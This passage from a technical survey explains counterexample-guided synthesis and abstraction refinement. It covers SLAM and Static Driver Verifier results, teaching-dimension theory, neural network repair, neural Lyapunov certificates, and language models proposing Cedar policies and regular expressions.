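In CEGIS, the specification stays fixed and each counterexample leads to a new candidate program. In CEGAR, both the specification and the system stay fixed, and a spurious counterexample changes only the simplified model. A real counterexample ends the loop, and someone then has to repair the system.

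An objection to an alignment proposal can call for either kind of change. Suppose a breaker describes a situation in which a proposed training method would produce a dangerous AI system. If the situation could arise, the builder has to change the proposal, as in CEGIS. Otherwise the proposal can stay, and the breaker's picture of how training works needs correcting, as in CEGAR. Objections are usually meant as reasons to change the proposal, so they resemble CEGIS more closely. But someone still has to decide whether the situation is possible. CEGAR does this by replaying the counterexample on the real system, which people can't do if nobody has built the system yet.

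### Guarantees for finite systems

The replay check ensures that every failure the loop reports is real. If the loop accepts the system, the system satisfies the property, because the abstract model includes every real run. Elimination here applies to false runs, which cannot return once a split has removed them because further splits only remove behaviours.

The loop also terminates on a finite system. Each refinement adds at least one abstract state, and there can't be more abstract states than real ones. If the system has N states and the first model has k, the loop needs at most N − k refinements. For ACTL* properties whose counterexamples are finite paths or paths that end in a cycle, Clarke and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Their theorem does not cover ACTL* properties with more complicated counterexamples, though they expected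 that the method could in principle handle these too.

In the worst case, the loop keeps splitting groups until the abstract model is as large as the original. To avoid this, each step should ideally use the coarsest refinement, the one that removes the false run with the fewest new groups. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm can find it quickly in every case.

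The tool divides the variables into clusters and groups the values of each cluster separately, so an abstract state is like a rectangle in a grid. The tool can only cut the grid along whole rows or columns, so separating the dead-end states from all the others may take more than one cut, although one would be enough if the tool could store arbitrary groups. Finding the coarsest refinement is difficult because of states like number 8 above, which may go on either side. If there are no such states, a fast algorithm finds it. The tool therefore treats all such states as bad states and runs the fast algorithm, which always removes the false run but may create more groups than necessary.

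The 2000 paper tests the tool against a standard model checker on five smaller designs. The standard checker leaves out variables irrelevant to the specification. The tool was faster on all five. On four the gain was modest, for example 170 seconds instead of 273. On the largest design, a PCI bus with ten properties to check, the tool took 546 seconds instead of 2,343.

The main test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The full design had about 61,500 lines of code in a hardware description language. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified it by hand to about 10,600 lines, with roughly 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). They had also checked this version with a method that explored only the parts of the state space the user selected. Clarke and colleagues translated it for their tool and first tried two of the best model checkers available, but both failed to verify it. Their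 own tool abstracted 144 of the roughly 350 variables, made three refinements and found a subtle, previously unknown error.

The "real system" in this experiment was a version that the engineers had simplified by hand, so the replay check shows only that the error occurs in that version. Whether it also occurs in the full design depends on how they simplified it, which the theorems do not cover.

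### Programs with unboundedly many states

The termination proof relies on refinement eventually running out of states to split. A program that works with whole numbers of any size has infinitely many states, so the proof does not apply. We can still use CEGAR on such programs by choosing a finite list of conditions, called predicates, and grouping states by which predicates hold. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ groups at each point in the program. A refinement adds predicates to the list.

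Microsoft Research developed this approach in SLAM, a project begun in early 2000. According to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004), the project's goal was to check automatically that a C program correctly uses the interface to an external library. SLAM became the core of Static Driver Verifier, a tool for checking Windows device drivers, the programs Windows uses to control hardware such as printers and network cards.

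Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, use a small program to show how a later version of SLAM finds a predicate:

```
x = y;
x = x + 1;
if (a > 0)
    a = a + 1;
if (x == y + 2)
    error;
```

At first the abstract program has no predicates, so it can take either branch at each test. The model checker reports a run that skips the first branch, takes the second and reaches the error. SLAM2 then works backwards through this run. The run reaches the error only if x equals y + 2 at the last test. Tracing this condition back through the two assignments to x gives y + 1 = y + 2, which is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious.

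SLAM2 adds the predicate x = y + 2. It does not add a > 0, because the contradiction does not involve a. In the new abstract program, the assignments make the predicate false and nothing afterwards changes x or y, so no run reaches the error. Tracking this one true-or-false value is enough to prove that the error is unreachable for all values of x, y and a.

### Refinement without end

For programs in general, it is undecidable whether a run can reach an error, so no method of choosing predicates can work in every case. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002), in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, give a program on which one natural method never finishes:

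```
x = 0;
while (x >= 0)
    x = x + 1;
if (y == 25)
    if (y != 25) {
        z = -1;
        while (z != 0)
            z = z - 1;
        error;
    }
```

The error is unreachable because y cannot both equal 25 and differ from 25. A person can see this without thinking about x or z.

Forward refinement takes its predicates from the states that the program can reach from its start after one step, two steps and so on. This gives x = 0, then x = 1, then x = 2. With the predicates up to x = 2, the abstract program places no constraint on x after the next increase. It therefore allows x to be negative, so a run can leave the first loop and reach the error. Adding x = 3 removes this spurious counterexample but still allows one that goes round the loop once more before leaving, and the same happens at every later refinement.

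Backward refinement starts at the error and works out what must have been true one step earlier, then two, and so on. It also produces an endless series in the loop at the bottom, z = 0, z = 1, z = 2, but it follows the path to the line before the loop as well. There z becomes −1, so the condition z = 0 turns into −1 = 0. This is impossible, but the procedure continues past it. Within four iterations it finds the predicates y ≠ 25 and y = 25, which are enough for the proof.

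The form of the predicates can also affect whether refinement succeeds. Forward refinement also succeeds on this program if the tool writes x = 0 as x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 remains true each time x increases, the abstract program can never leave the first loop.

*Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, by Manevich, Field and colleagues, describes a similar choice for a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and then requires x to be less than 10. One refinement records the exact values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Another uses the existing bound x < 7 and adds the bounds x < 8, x < 9 and x < 10. Both remove the same spurious counterexample. The paper compares three definitions of the best refinement. Under two of them, choosing the best refinement for each counterexample does not always produce the best overall abstraction.

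Since no method can succeed on every correct program, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani compare refinement with an imaginary method that is guided by an oracle. This method calculates which states can lead to an error. When the calculation might otherwise go on forever, the method can enlarge the set of states by dropping a condition, for example by replacing "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n" with "x ≥ 0". The oracle always makes the right choice of which conditions to drop and when. The researchers prove that whenever this method can prove a program correct by working backwards, backward refinement can do so without an oracle, a property they call relative completeness. The corresponding claim for forward refinement is false. In the example program, the method would finish because the oracle would drop every condition on x, while forward refinement goes on forever. The theorem puts no limit on how long backward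 refinement takes, and it doesn't cover programs on which the oracle-guided method fails.

Endless refinement is only a problem for correct programs. A program that can reach an error does so in a finite number of steps, and Ball and colleagues note that these methods are easy to adapt so that they always find it. While the loop is still running, a user cannot tell whether the program is correct and needs more predicates, or has an error that the loop has not reached yet.

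### Static Driver Verifier in use

Static Driver Verifier limits time and memory so that refinement cannot go on forever. A check therefore ends in a proof, an error that has passed the replay check, or no useful result. The 2010 paper on SLAM2 reports how often each outcome occurred when Microsoft's test teams checked 69 drivers against up to 83 rules for using the Windows kernel. Some of the drivers were real products, but others were samples or test programs with deliberate errors, so the results do not show how common errors are in ordinary drivers.

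| | Version 1.6 with SLAM1 | Version 2.0 with SLAM1 | Version 2.0 with SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Passed | not given | 5,040 | 5,028 |
| No useful result | 285 | 123 | 187 |
| Errors reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False errors among these | 31 | 51 | 2 |

In both columns for version 2.0, 2,477 of the passes needed no refinement, because a quick preliminary analysis showed that the program could not reach the error.

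The paper claims that false alarms fell from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent. The first figure appears to be the sum of two percentages with different bases: 6 per cent of all checks gave no useful result, and 19.7 per cent of the reported errors were false. As a share of all checks, the two kinds of failure together fell from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent. With the same version of the rules as SLAM2, SLAM1 had a rate of 3.0 per cent. SLAM2's clear advantage was that programmers could trust its error reports, since only 2 of 512 were false, compared with 51 of 564 for SLAM1.

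A false error can pass the replay check because the check uses C code in place of the Windows kernel. A mistake in this stand-in code or in a rule can make a correct driver look faulty. Much of the improvement between versions 1.6 and 2.0 came from correcting the rules and the stand-in code. For a newer class of smaller drivers, the rate of false errors fell from 25 per cent to zero between the two versions, even with SLAM1.

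SLAM also does not always eliminate a spurious counterexample. To save time, it only approximates the abstract program, and the approximation may still allow the false run after the new predicates are added. The same counterexample can then recur and lead to the same predicates. When it does, SLAM2 looks for other contradictions in the same run and gives up if it finds nothing new. This happened in 16 of the 5,727 checks, compared with 30 for SLAM1.

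Some of SLAM1's passes were probably wrong. When it tried to remove false runs, it sometimes removed transitions that the real program has, so its abstract program no longer included every real behaviour. Ball and colleagues call the result "false verification". SLAM2 ran out of time or memory on 64 checks that SLAM1 had passed. Ball and colleagues had strong evidence that SLAM1 passed these checks because it had removed too many transitions, but they did not investigate each case. On two other checks, SLAM2 reported a pass where SLAM1 had found a true error, which they were still investigating. The soundness theorem applies to the algorithm, so a tool that departs from the algorithm, by mistake or to save time, can lose the guarantee without any visible sign.

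Microsoft considered SLAM2 reliable enough to require its own drivers to pass Static Driver Verifier before it shipped them with Windows 7.

### Current tools

Verification tools now compete every year on a common set of programs. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe the latest competition, which evaluated 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks for programs in C. Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of processor time per task. It earned two points for a correct proof and lost 32 for a wrong one. It earned one point for finding a real error and lost 16 for a false alarm.

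In most of the competition's categories, a tool that reports an error must also supply a description of the failing run, called a witness, and it gets the point only if a separate program confirms the witness. This is like CEGAR's replay check, except that a different tool carries it out. The competition requires witnesses for many proofs too, but for programs with arrays or complicated memory use there is often no suitable format or checker yet.

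Leading tools still use CEGAR. Ultimate Automizer, which uses spurious counterexamples to refine its model of a program, won the overall ranking at SV-COMP for the fourth year in a row, according to ULTIMATE's *Awards* page. CPAchecker, which includes CEGAR among several methods, came first in the category for proving that a program cannot reach an error, according to SV-COMP (2026). Both tools combine many techniques, so their rankings do not show how much CEGAR contributes to their success.

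## How many counterexamples are needed, and when the loop never ends

A loop over finitely many candidates always ends, but the proven limit may be far more rounds than anyone could wait for, as it is for Sketch. Jha and Seshia instead ask how few counterexamples could be enough. They treat the loop as a game between a learner, who tries to find the right candidate, and a teacher, who knows which one it is. They also study games with infinitely many candidates, which may never end.

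### The teaching dimension

In this game, a candidate is a set of items, such as the years that a rule counts as leap years. An example is one item together with the information whether it belongs to the right set. The teacher wants to show as few examples as possible, but enough that only the right candidate fits them all. Some candidates need more examples than others. The teaching dimension, a measure that Jha and Seshia take from Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, is the number for the candidate that needs the most. For a candidate space C,

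Each candidate c in C has a shortest list of examples that fits c and no other candidate. TD(C) is the length of the longest of these lists.

Suppose the candidates are the sets {0, …, i} for every i from 0 to 1,000. To teach {0, …, 412}, the teacher only has to show that 412 is in the set and 413 is not. No candidate needs more than two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2, although there are 1,001 candidates.

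Suppose the candidates are the empty set and the n sets {1}, {2}, …, {n}. If the right one is {7}, the single example "7 is in the set" is enough. If the right one is the empty set, the teacher can only show items that are not in it. The example "7 is not in the set" rules out only {7}, so the teacher needs n examples. A synthesizer that proposes {1}, {2}, {3} and so on will likewise get n counterexamples, each removing one candidate.

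The teaching dimension here is n, one less than the number of candidates. This is the highest possible value, because the teacher can rule out each wrong candidate with one item on which it differs from the right one, which takes at most |C| − 1 examples.

Jha and Seshia prove that, in the worst case, no loop can single out the right candidate with fewer examples than the teaching dimension. If one could, a teacher could use the same examples and need fewer than the teaching dimension. But a loop may be able to stop before its examples have ruled out all the other candidates, if the verifier can certify that a proposal is correct. In the example, where the right set is either empty or has one element, the synthesizer can propose the empty set first. If that is wrong, the counterexample is the one element of the right set, and the next proposal succeeds, so the loop never needs more than one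 counterexample. The theorem limits only what the learner can conclude from examples, and it assumes that just one candidate is right, while many specifications accept several.

For most programming languages, nobody knows how large the teaching dimension is. A general lower bound is the VC dimension divided by the logarithm of the number of candidates. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the candidates show every possible combination of answers. This bound can be very weak. For example, a lookup table with d one-bit entries has 2ᵈ possible contents, so the base-2 logarithm is d. The VC dimension is also d, which makes the lower bound one example, but the teacher has to show all d entries.

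Even a teacher who knows the right candidate may find it hard to choose the shortest list. Suppose there are six wrong candidates, A to F, and three inputs that expose them:

| Input | Wrong candidates that fail on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

Input 1 exposes the most candidates, but a teacher who starts with it still needs inputs 2 and 3 to expose E and F, and those two alone would have exposed every candidate. Choosing the fewest inputs that expose every candidate is a set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Jha and Seshia use set cover to prove that solving a synthesis problem with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard.

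### Infinitely many candidates

Suppose a synthesizer can propose only sets of the form {0, …, i}, and the specification requires the set of all natural numbers. The synthesizer proposes {0}, and the verifier returns a missing number, 1. The synthesizer then proposes {0, 1}, and the verifier returns 2. If the verifier returns a million instead of 2, the synthesizer proposes {0, …, 1,000,000}, which also fails. The loop never ends, because each counterexample only raises i and no finite i is enough.

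No candidate is right, but the loop can never report this. The set that runs from 0 to the largest number the verifier has returned so far contains all the numbers returned, so there is always another candidate to try. Each counterexample rules out only finitely many candidates, whereas three inputs were enough to rule out infinitely many leap-year rules of the form "divisible by n". The successive candidates resemble the predicates x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 that can keep abstraction refinement going forever.

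Adding the right answer, here the set of all natural numbers, to the candidate space may not help. A synthesizer that always chooses the smallest set that fits the counterexamples so far will never propose it. If the synthesizer proposes the set of all natural numbers first, it succeeds immediately. Starting with that set also works if the right set is finite, say {0, …, 3}. The verifier then returns a number outside the right set, such as 50, which leaves only the 50 sets from {0} to {0, …, 49}.

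Since these loops may not end, Jha and Seshia use a weaker standard of success. From some round on, the synthesizer must keep proposing the right set, but it does not have to detect that it has succeeded. This standard goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages from examples. In Jha and Seshia's version, the synthesizer receives positive examples, which are items in the right set, one after another until every such item has appeared. It also receives counterexamples, which are items that the current candidate wrongly includes.

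### Smallest counterexamples and limited searches

Small counterexamples make errors easier to locate, but Jha and Seshia prove that returning the smallest counterexample, instead of the first one found, does not let the loop solve any additional problems. This is because the synthesizer can work out the smallest counterexample from any other. Suppose the right set is {0, …, 3}, the candidate is {0, …, 10} and the verifier returns 9. The synthesizer can then submit {0}, {1}, {2} and so on as separate candidates. The verifier finds no counterexample to the first four but rejects {4}, so 4 is the smallest counterexample. For this to work, the verifier has to answer questions about sets that the synthesizer is not proposing as solutions.

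The theorem gives no bound on how quickly the loop succeeds. The smallest counterexample can be the least useful, as in Abate and colleagues' search for the constant 334,455.

Limiting the verifier's search is more serious. Bounded model checking looks only for failures within a fixed number of steps, and engineers often simulate a system only for about as long as the longest run they know to be correct. Jha and Seshia model this practice with a verifier that looks no further than the largest positive example so far. Suppose the right set is {0, …, 3} and the candidate is {0, …, 10}. No positive example can be larger than 3, so the verifier checks at most the numbers from 0 to 3. Both sets contain these numbers, so it finds no counterexample, even though the candidate wrongly includes 4 through 10.

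A synthesizer could avoid this mistake by always proposing {0, …, m}, where m is the largest positive example so far. It would arrive at {0, …, 3} without any counterexamples. Jha and Seshia use the sets {0, …, i} to prove that this kind of limit makes some problems unsolvable, but their proof does not account for this strategy. Their proof for verifiers with a fixed limit has a similar gap, because the learner they describe uses only positive examples and would work equally well with a limited verifier.

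Both results hold if the set of all natural numbers is also a candidate and positive examples may repeat. Suppose the verifier checks only numbers up to 100, or only up to the largest positive example so far. A teacher shows the numbers from 0 to 100 repeatedly, and the verifier finds no counterexample to any candidate. If the synthesizer never settles on {0, …, 100}, it fails when that set is correct. If it does settle, the teacher adds 101 and repeats the longer list until the synthesizer settles on {0, …, 101}, then continues in the same way with 102 and each later number. Every natural number eventually appears, so the correct answer is the set of all natural numbers, but the synthesizer keeps changing its proposal forever. With an unlimited verifier, the synthesizer could have proposed the set of all natural numbers at the start and learned from the reply whether the correct set was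 finite.

### Repairing a neural network

A neural network calculates its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters, which can take any real value, so there are infinitely many candidates. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies loops that change a trained network's parameters until it meets a formal specification. The specification gives a set of inputs, such as a range for each sensor reading, and a condition that the output must satisfy for all of them. In each round, the synthesizer finds the parameters that perform best on the original task while satisfying the condition on every counterexample so far. The verifier then looks for another input whose output violates it.

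Boetius and colleagues show with a small example that such a loop may never end. The "network" has one parameter θ and computes θ − x. The specification requires the output to be nonnegative for every x from 0 to 1, so θ must be at least 1. The synthesizer starts with θ = 0 and always picks the θ closest to 0 that satisfies the conditions so far. If the verifier returns x = 1, where the violation is largest, the next θ is 1 and the repair is complete. But if it returns 1/6, θ becomes 1/6, and the verifier can then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it, so θ never reaches the required value of 1.

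This loop can fail to terminate even though a correct θ exists, every counterexample is genuine, the verifier always finds one if there is one, and each new θ is consistent with all those found so far. The synthesizer can make infinitely many improvements that together move θ less than halfway to a correct value. A synthesizer that always set θ at least 0.01 above the latest counterexample would finish after at most 100 counterexamples, although θ might end up slightly larger than necessary.

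This is consistent with Jha and Seshia's result that the choice of counterexample makes no difference to what a loop can achieve, because their setting is different. Their synthesizer works with natural numbers, so only finitely many numbers are smaller than a given counterexample, and it can query each one. The repair loop has infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1, and its synthesizer follows a fixed procedure without making queries of its own.

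Boetius and colleagues prove the following about when the loop ends. The first four rows assume that the verifier always returns the input with the largest violation.

| What the loop repairs | Inputs in the specification | Does it always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single neuron | A range for each input | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Not known |
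| Neural network | Unbounded | No |
| Any of these, with arbitrary counterexamples | Any | No |

For linear models, the largest violation is always at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, and none can be a counterexample twice, so the loop ends for the same reason as Sketch's. The proof for single neurons is similar. In a larger network, the largest violation may be anywhere inside the region and may move whenever the parameters change. Most specifications used in practice cover bounded sets of inputs, and whether the loop always ends for larger networks with such specifications is still an open question.

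In experiments, the loop ended even with arbitrary counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for recognising handwritten digits and for controlling aircraft, among others. On these two, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the largest violation. Searching for the largest violation often reduced the number of rounds, but the search took more time than this saved. Repairing the digit networks took even less time when a falsifier, a fast search that may miss counterexamples, ran first and the verifier took over once the falsifier found nothing more. Why the loop ends in practice with arbitrary counterexamples is still an open question.

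Some linear models can be repaired without a loop. Boetius and colleagues studied models with a single input that form part of a database index. The largest violation must be at one end of the input range, so each requirement reduces to two conditions, which an optimiser can solve directly. Under the stricter of two limits on the models' error, 72 per cent of the models met the specification after this procedure, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two earlier loops. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28 per cent presumably cannot be repaired, which the loops' failure alone could not have shown.

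### Proving that a controlled system is stable

Control engineers use a similar loop to prove that a machine will return to its resting state after a disturbance. Let x be the state of the machine, for example the angle and speed of a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The state changes according to dx/dt = f(x), where the function f includes the effect of the controller. The resting state is x = 0. There are infinitely many possible runs, so nobody can simulate them all.

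A Lyapunov function V makes this unnecessary. It assigns a number to each state, much like the energy of a physical system, and has to meet three conditions in some region around 0:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
3. ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other state x.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If V always decreases and is smallest at 0, a system that starts close enough to 0 must return there.

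Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, test their tool on a system with two state variables, x and y, that change at the rates −x + xy and −y. An obvious candidate is V = x² + y². Its rate of change is

2x(−x + xy) + 2y(−y) = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y².

At x = 3 and y = 2, this is 18 − 8 = 10. V increases there, so this state is a counterexample. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works. If we write s for x²/(1 + x²), which is always at least 0 and less than 1, its rate of change is

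−2(y² − sy + s) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)],

which is negative everywhere except at the resting state. No polynomial meets the conditions over the whole plane, so a search restricted to polynomials would fail there. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, therefore use a neural network for V and train it together with the controller. Training starts with a random sample of states and adjusts the parameters to reduce

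the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x)) over the sample, plus V(0)².

This quantity is zero if the sample contains no violations. The SMT solver dReal then searches the whole region for a state that violates the second or third condition. Chang and colleagues add the states it finds to the sample and train again, until the solver finds no more.

Sketch's synthesizer must produce a program that is correct on every earlier counterexample. Training a network only reduces the average loss, so the next network may fail again on a state that the solver has already returned. There is no proof that the loop ends, and if it runs for a long time, the user cannot tell whether the system is unstable, the network is too small to represent a suitable V, or training has got stuck.

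### The solver's tolerance

Exact calculation with functions like these is often impossible, so dReal works with a small tolerance δ. If it reports no violation, there is none, but a counterexample it returns may be spurious, because the state may only come within δ of a violation. For example, V may be decreasing there, but too slowly for the solver to distinguish the rate from zero.

A false counterexample does much less harm here than in Sketch, because the solver supplies only a state, not a "correct" value for it. The three conditions must hold in that state anyway, so adding it to the sample never imposes a wrong requirement. The tolerance can still prevent the loop from ending if the solver keeps rejecting a V that meets the conditions by too small a margin. Yarbrough and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a small penalty during training for states that only just meet the conditions.

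Very close to the resting state, the margin is always too small, because both V and its rate of change approach zero there. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a ball around 0 from the search. They describe disturbances inside it as physically insignificant, but for a two-link robot the ball has a radius of 0.1, while the region they certify has a radius of only 0.5. The ball's radius is 0.1 because they set ε to 0.01, and ε limits the squared distance from 0. At best, the proof then shows that the robot gets and stays close to its resting state, not that it comes to rest there.

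*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a better excluded region, the set of all states where V is below some small value. V decreases at the edge of this region, so a run that enters it cannot leave.

Chang and colleagues found certificates for four systems with two to six state variables. The regions in which they could guarantee stability were 300 to 600 per cent larger than with a standard method that treats the system as linear near its resting state. Training took from 13 times as long as the solver on the two-link robot to about 180 times as long on a path-following vehicle. For the robot and a model of a hovering aircraft, they relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the solver proved something a little weaker than the three conditions.

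### Larger systems

Later researchers have tried to speed up both halves of the loop. *PolarNet* (2026) describes methods that replace the SMT solver with a search that moves step by step towards larger violations. This makes training more efficient, but the search is approximate, so it can miss violations and cannot prove that none exist. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check for a related kind of certificate, which proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It trains on whole sets of states instead of single ones, so a certificate is valid as soon as training converges. According to the paper, the established tool Fossil often needs many rounds of training and checking for such certificates, each with up to 1,000 passes over the training data.

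Yarbrough and colleagues keep the loop but check the network piece by piece. They use a network whose function V is made up of flat pieces. On each piece, V is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough for the second condition. V also has a constant slope on each piece, which makes the third condition easier to check. Their tool excludes only states within 10⁻⁶ of the resting state, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, which relies on dReal.

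They compared the tools on a model of an epidemic that spreads between connected groups of people, with one state variable for each group. They limited each run to one hour.

| State variables | Fossil (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 112 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 111 (4 of 5 runs) | 8.3 |
| 7 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | 13 |
| 8 | no result | 30 |
| 9 | no result | 17 |
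| 10 | no result | 77 |

Fossil was faster on the two smallest systems, but of the two tools, only Hyperlyve handled more than seven variables. The tools used networks of different types and sizes, so the difference in their times may not be due to the checking methods alone. Hyperlyve's hardest test, a robot arm with four state variables and a neural-network controller, took 3,194 seconds, close to the time limit. Even in that test, the network for V had only 42 neurons.

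Success can also depend on the random seed used for training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate on a pendulum and a unicycle, but with only four seeds for each setting.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a network of this kind is co-NP-complete, so almost certainly no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their checker is sound, and it is complete if it has no time limit. But they cannot bound how long a single check takes, so the loop may get stuck in one round, as well as run for infinitely many rounds.

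### What the certificate covers

A Lyapunov function can meet all three conditions in a region without guaranteeing that every run that starts there stays there. As Chang and colleagues point out, a system may move far away before it comes back, and the conditions may not hold outside the region. To rule this out, they look for a value β such that all states with V(x) ≤ β lie inside the region. V can only decrease, so a run that starts in one of these states never leaves the set. Yarbrough and colleagues count it as an advantage that Hyperlyve certifies a whole box of states, which is usually larger than the regions that some other tools certify. But those tools certify regions of attraction, from which every run returns to the resting state, while some runs that start in the box may leave it.

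The certificate also depends on f. Chang and colleagues' algorithm takes f as an input and uses it in both the training and the solver to calculate whether V decreases. Suppose f gives the rate of change of a machine's state x as ax + u, where u is the controller's action and a = 1. The controller u = −2x makes this rate −x, so V = x² changes at the rate −2x² and is a valid Lyapunov function. If a is really 3, the state changes at the rate 3x − 2x = x and moves away from 0. The proof is still correct for a = 1, and running the loop for longer would not reveal the error in a, because every counterexample comes from the same model.

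## Language models as proposers, with and without a sound checker

A language model used as the synthesizer can propose a candidate that fails on a counterexample it has already been given, just as a neural network that represents a Lyapunov function can fail again on a state the solver has already returned. In a counterexample-guided loop, the model's prompt contains the task, earlier candidates and the counterexamples to them, and its reply is a new candidate. Nothing forces that candidate to be consistent with the prompt.

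### An old error can return

Sketch's solver cannot return a candidate that fails on an earlier counterexample, because every counterexample is a constraint in its formula. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUTOCEDAR* that a language model keeps no exact record of the candidates that are still possible. It can correct a fault in response to a counterexample and reintroduce the same fault two rounds later.

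A wrapper program can restore part of the guarantee by storing every counterexample and testing each new candidate on all of them. It then rejects any candidate that repeats an old error, but that candidate still uses up an attempt, and the next one may repeat the error too.

The limit of one round per candidate no longer applies either, because a language model can propose the same candidate again. The only remaining guarantee is probabilistic. If every attempt has at least probability p of being correct, regardless of earlier attempts, then the probability of n failures in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2, this bound is about 17 per cent after 8 attempts and 0.4 per cent after 25. But p is unknown for a new problem, and it may be zero if the model keeps misreading the task. Practical loops therefore stop after a fixed number of attempts, and stopping without an answer does not show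 that no correct candidate exists.

Sound acceptance depends only on the verifier. If the verifier accepts only correct candidates, it doesn't matter whether a solver, a language model or a random generator proposed them. Counterexamples also remain genuine when a language model proposes the candidates, as long as the verifier produces the counterexamples.

### An exact check on access policies

AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, writes policies that determine who may do what in an application. It writes them in Cedar, a language in which a policy is a list of "permit" and "forbid" rules. The policy allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. In the paper's running example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track.

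Before the model writes the policy, AutoCedar fixes a formal target made up of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, such as downloads by band members of tracks that are not under embargo. A ceiling is a set that the allowed requests must not go beyond. For each kind of request, the policy has to satisfy

L ⊆ P ⊆ U,

where P is the set of requests it allows, L contains every request in some floor, and U contains the requests that lie within all the ceilings. A target can also require the policy to allow at least one request from a given set. Cedar's analysis tool translates each condition into a formula for an SMT solver, which decides it for all possible requests. A policy that passes therefore provably meets the target, though the target itself may be wrong.

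To show what happens after a failure, Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a correct policy by hand. The tool returned a request in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads a track under embargo. With only a "fail", the model would have to guess whether the policy allows too much or too little. AutoCedar determines which from the type of check that failed, and adds an instruction to the counterexample telling the model to tighten the policy if it exceeds a ceiling or loosen it if it falls short of a floor. AutoCedar also compares each candidate with the earlier ones and warns the model when it is repeating itself, though the model can still make the same error again. After 20 attempts, AutoCedar stops and reports how many checks still fail.

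The researchers tested the loop on 221 tasks that come with a ready-made target. GPT-5.5, set to low reasoning effort, solved all of them in 1.67 attempts on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also solved all of them and needed 2.51 attempts. On 100 of these tasks, the researchers varied the information that GPT-5.5 received:

| Information given to the model | Tasks solved | Violations left per task |
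|---|---|---|
| Description and vocabulary, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same plus the formal target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the tool's own output | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's instructions | 100 | 0.00 |

Most of these tasks did not need a loop. The ten extra tasks in the third row may come from the counterexamples or just from more attempts, since the experiment did not test letting the model retry when told only that it had failed. The last six come from better feedback, because the average number of attempts hardly changed (2.37 and 2.20).

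When AutoCedar calculates the target itself, the loop doesn't need to search, because joining all the floors into one policy always meets the target, as Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge. The search matters when the target comes from elsewhere, since it may then require the policy to allow something that no floor contains.

A separate test compared complete policies with 200 reference policies that the researchers compiled independently. AutoCedar, using GPT-6-Luna, matched the reference in 178 cases. Of its other 22 runs, three did not finish and 19 produced policies that met a wrong target. GPT-6-Luna matched the reference in 132 cases when it wrote the policy directly.

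### Choosing the counterexamples for a regular expression

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, (ab)\* stands for any number of copies of "ab", including none. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find an unknown expression from strings labelled as inside or outside the set it describes. This is close to the problem Angluin studied in 1987.

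The checker has the correct expression and builds a finite machine that accepts exactly the strings matched by either that expression or the candidate, but not both. If the machine accepts no string, the two expressions are equivalent, so the checker's acceptance of the candidate is a proof for all of the infinitely many strings. Otherwise, every string the machine accepts is a genuine counterexample. If the correct expression is (ab)\* and the candidate is a\*b\*, the candidate wrongly excludes "abab" and wrongly includes "aab".

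Liu and colleagues found that the models often proposed expressions that contradicted examples in their prompt, so they added an inner loop. It tests each proposal on all the examples so far and returns any that fail to the model with their mistakes. After three tries, the system continues with the best proposal, even if it still gets some old examples wrong. In each round, the model also has to explain why its last expression failed, which the paper calls reflection.

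The counterexamples also changed form, from single strings to clusters. In the machine that finds disagreements, several characters often lead to the same next state, so many counterexamples differ only in ways that don't matter. A cluster combines these into one pattern. For instance, S[0-9]#run stands for the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run.

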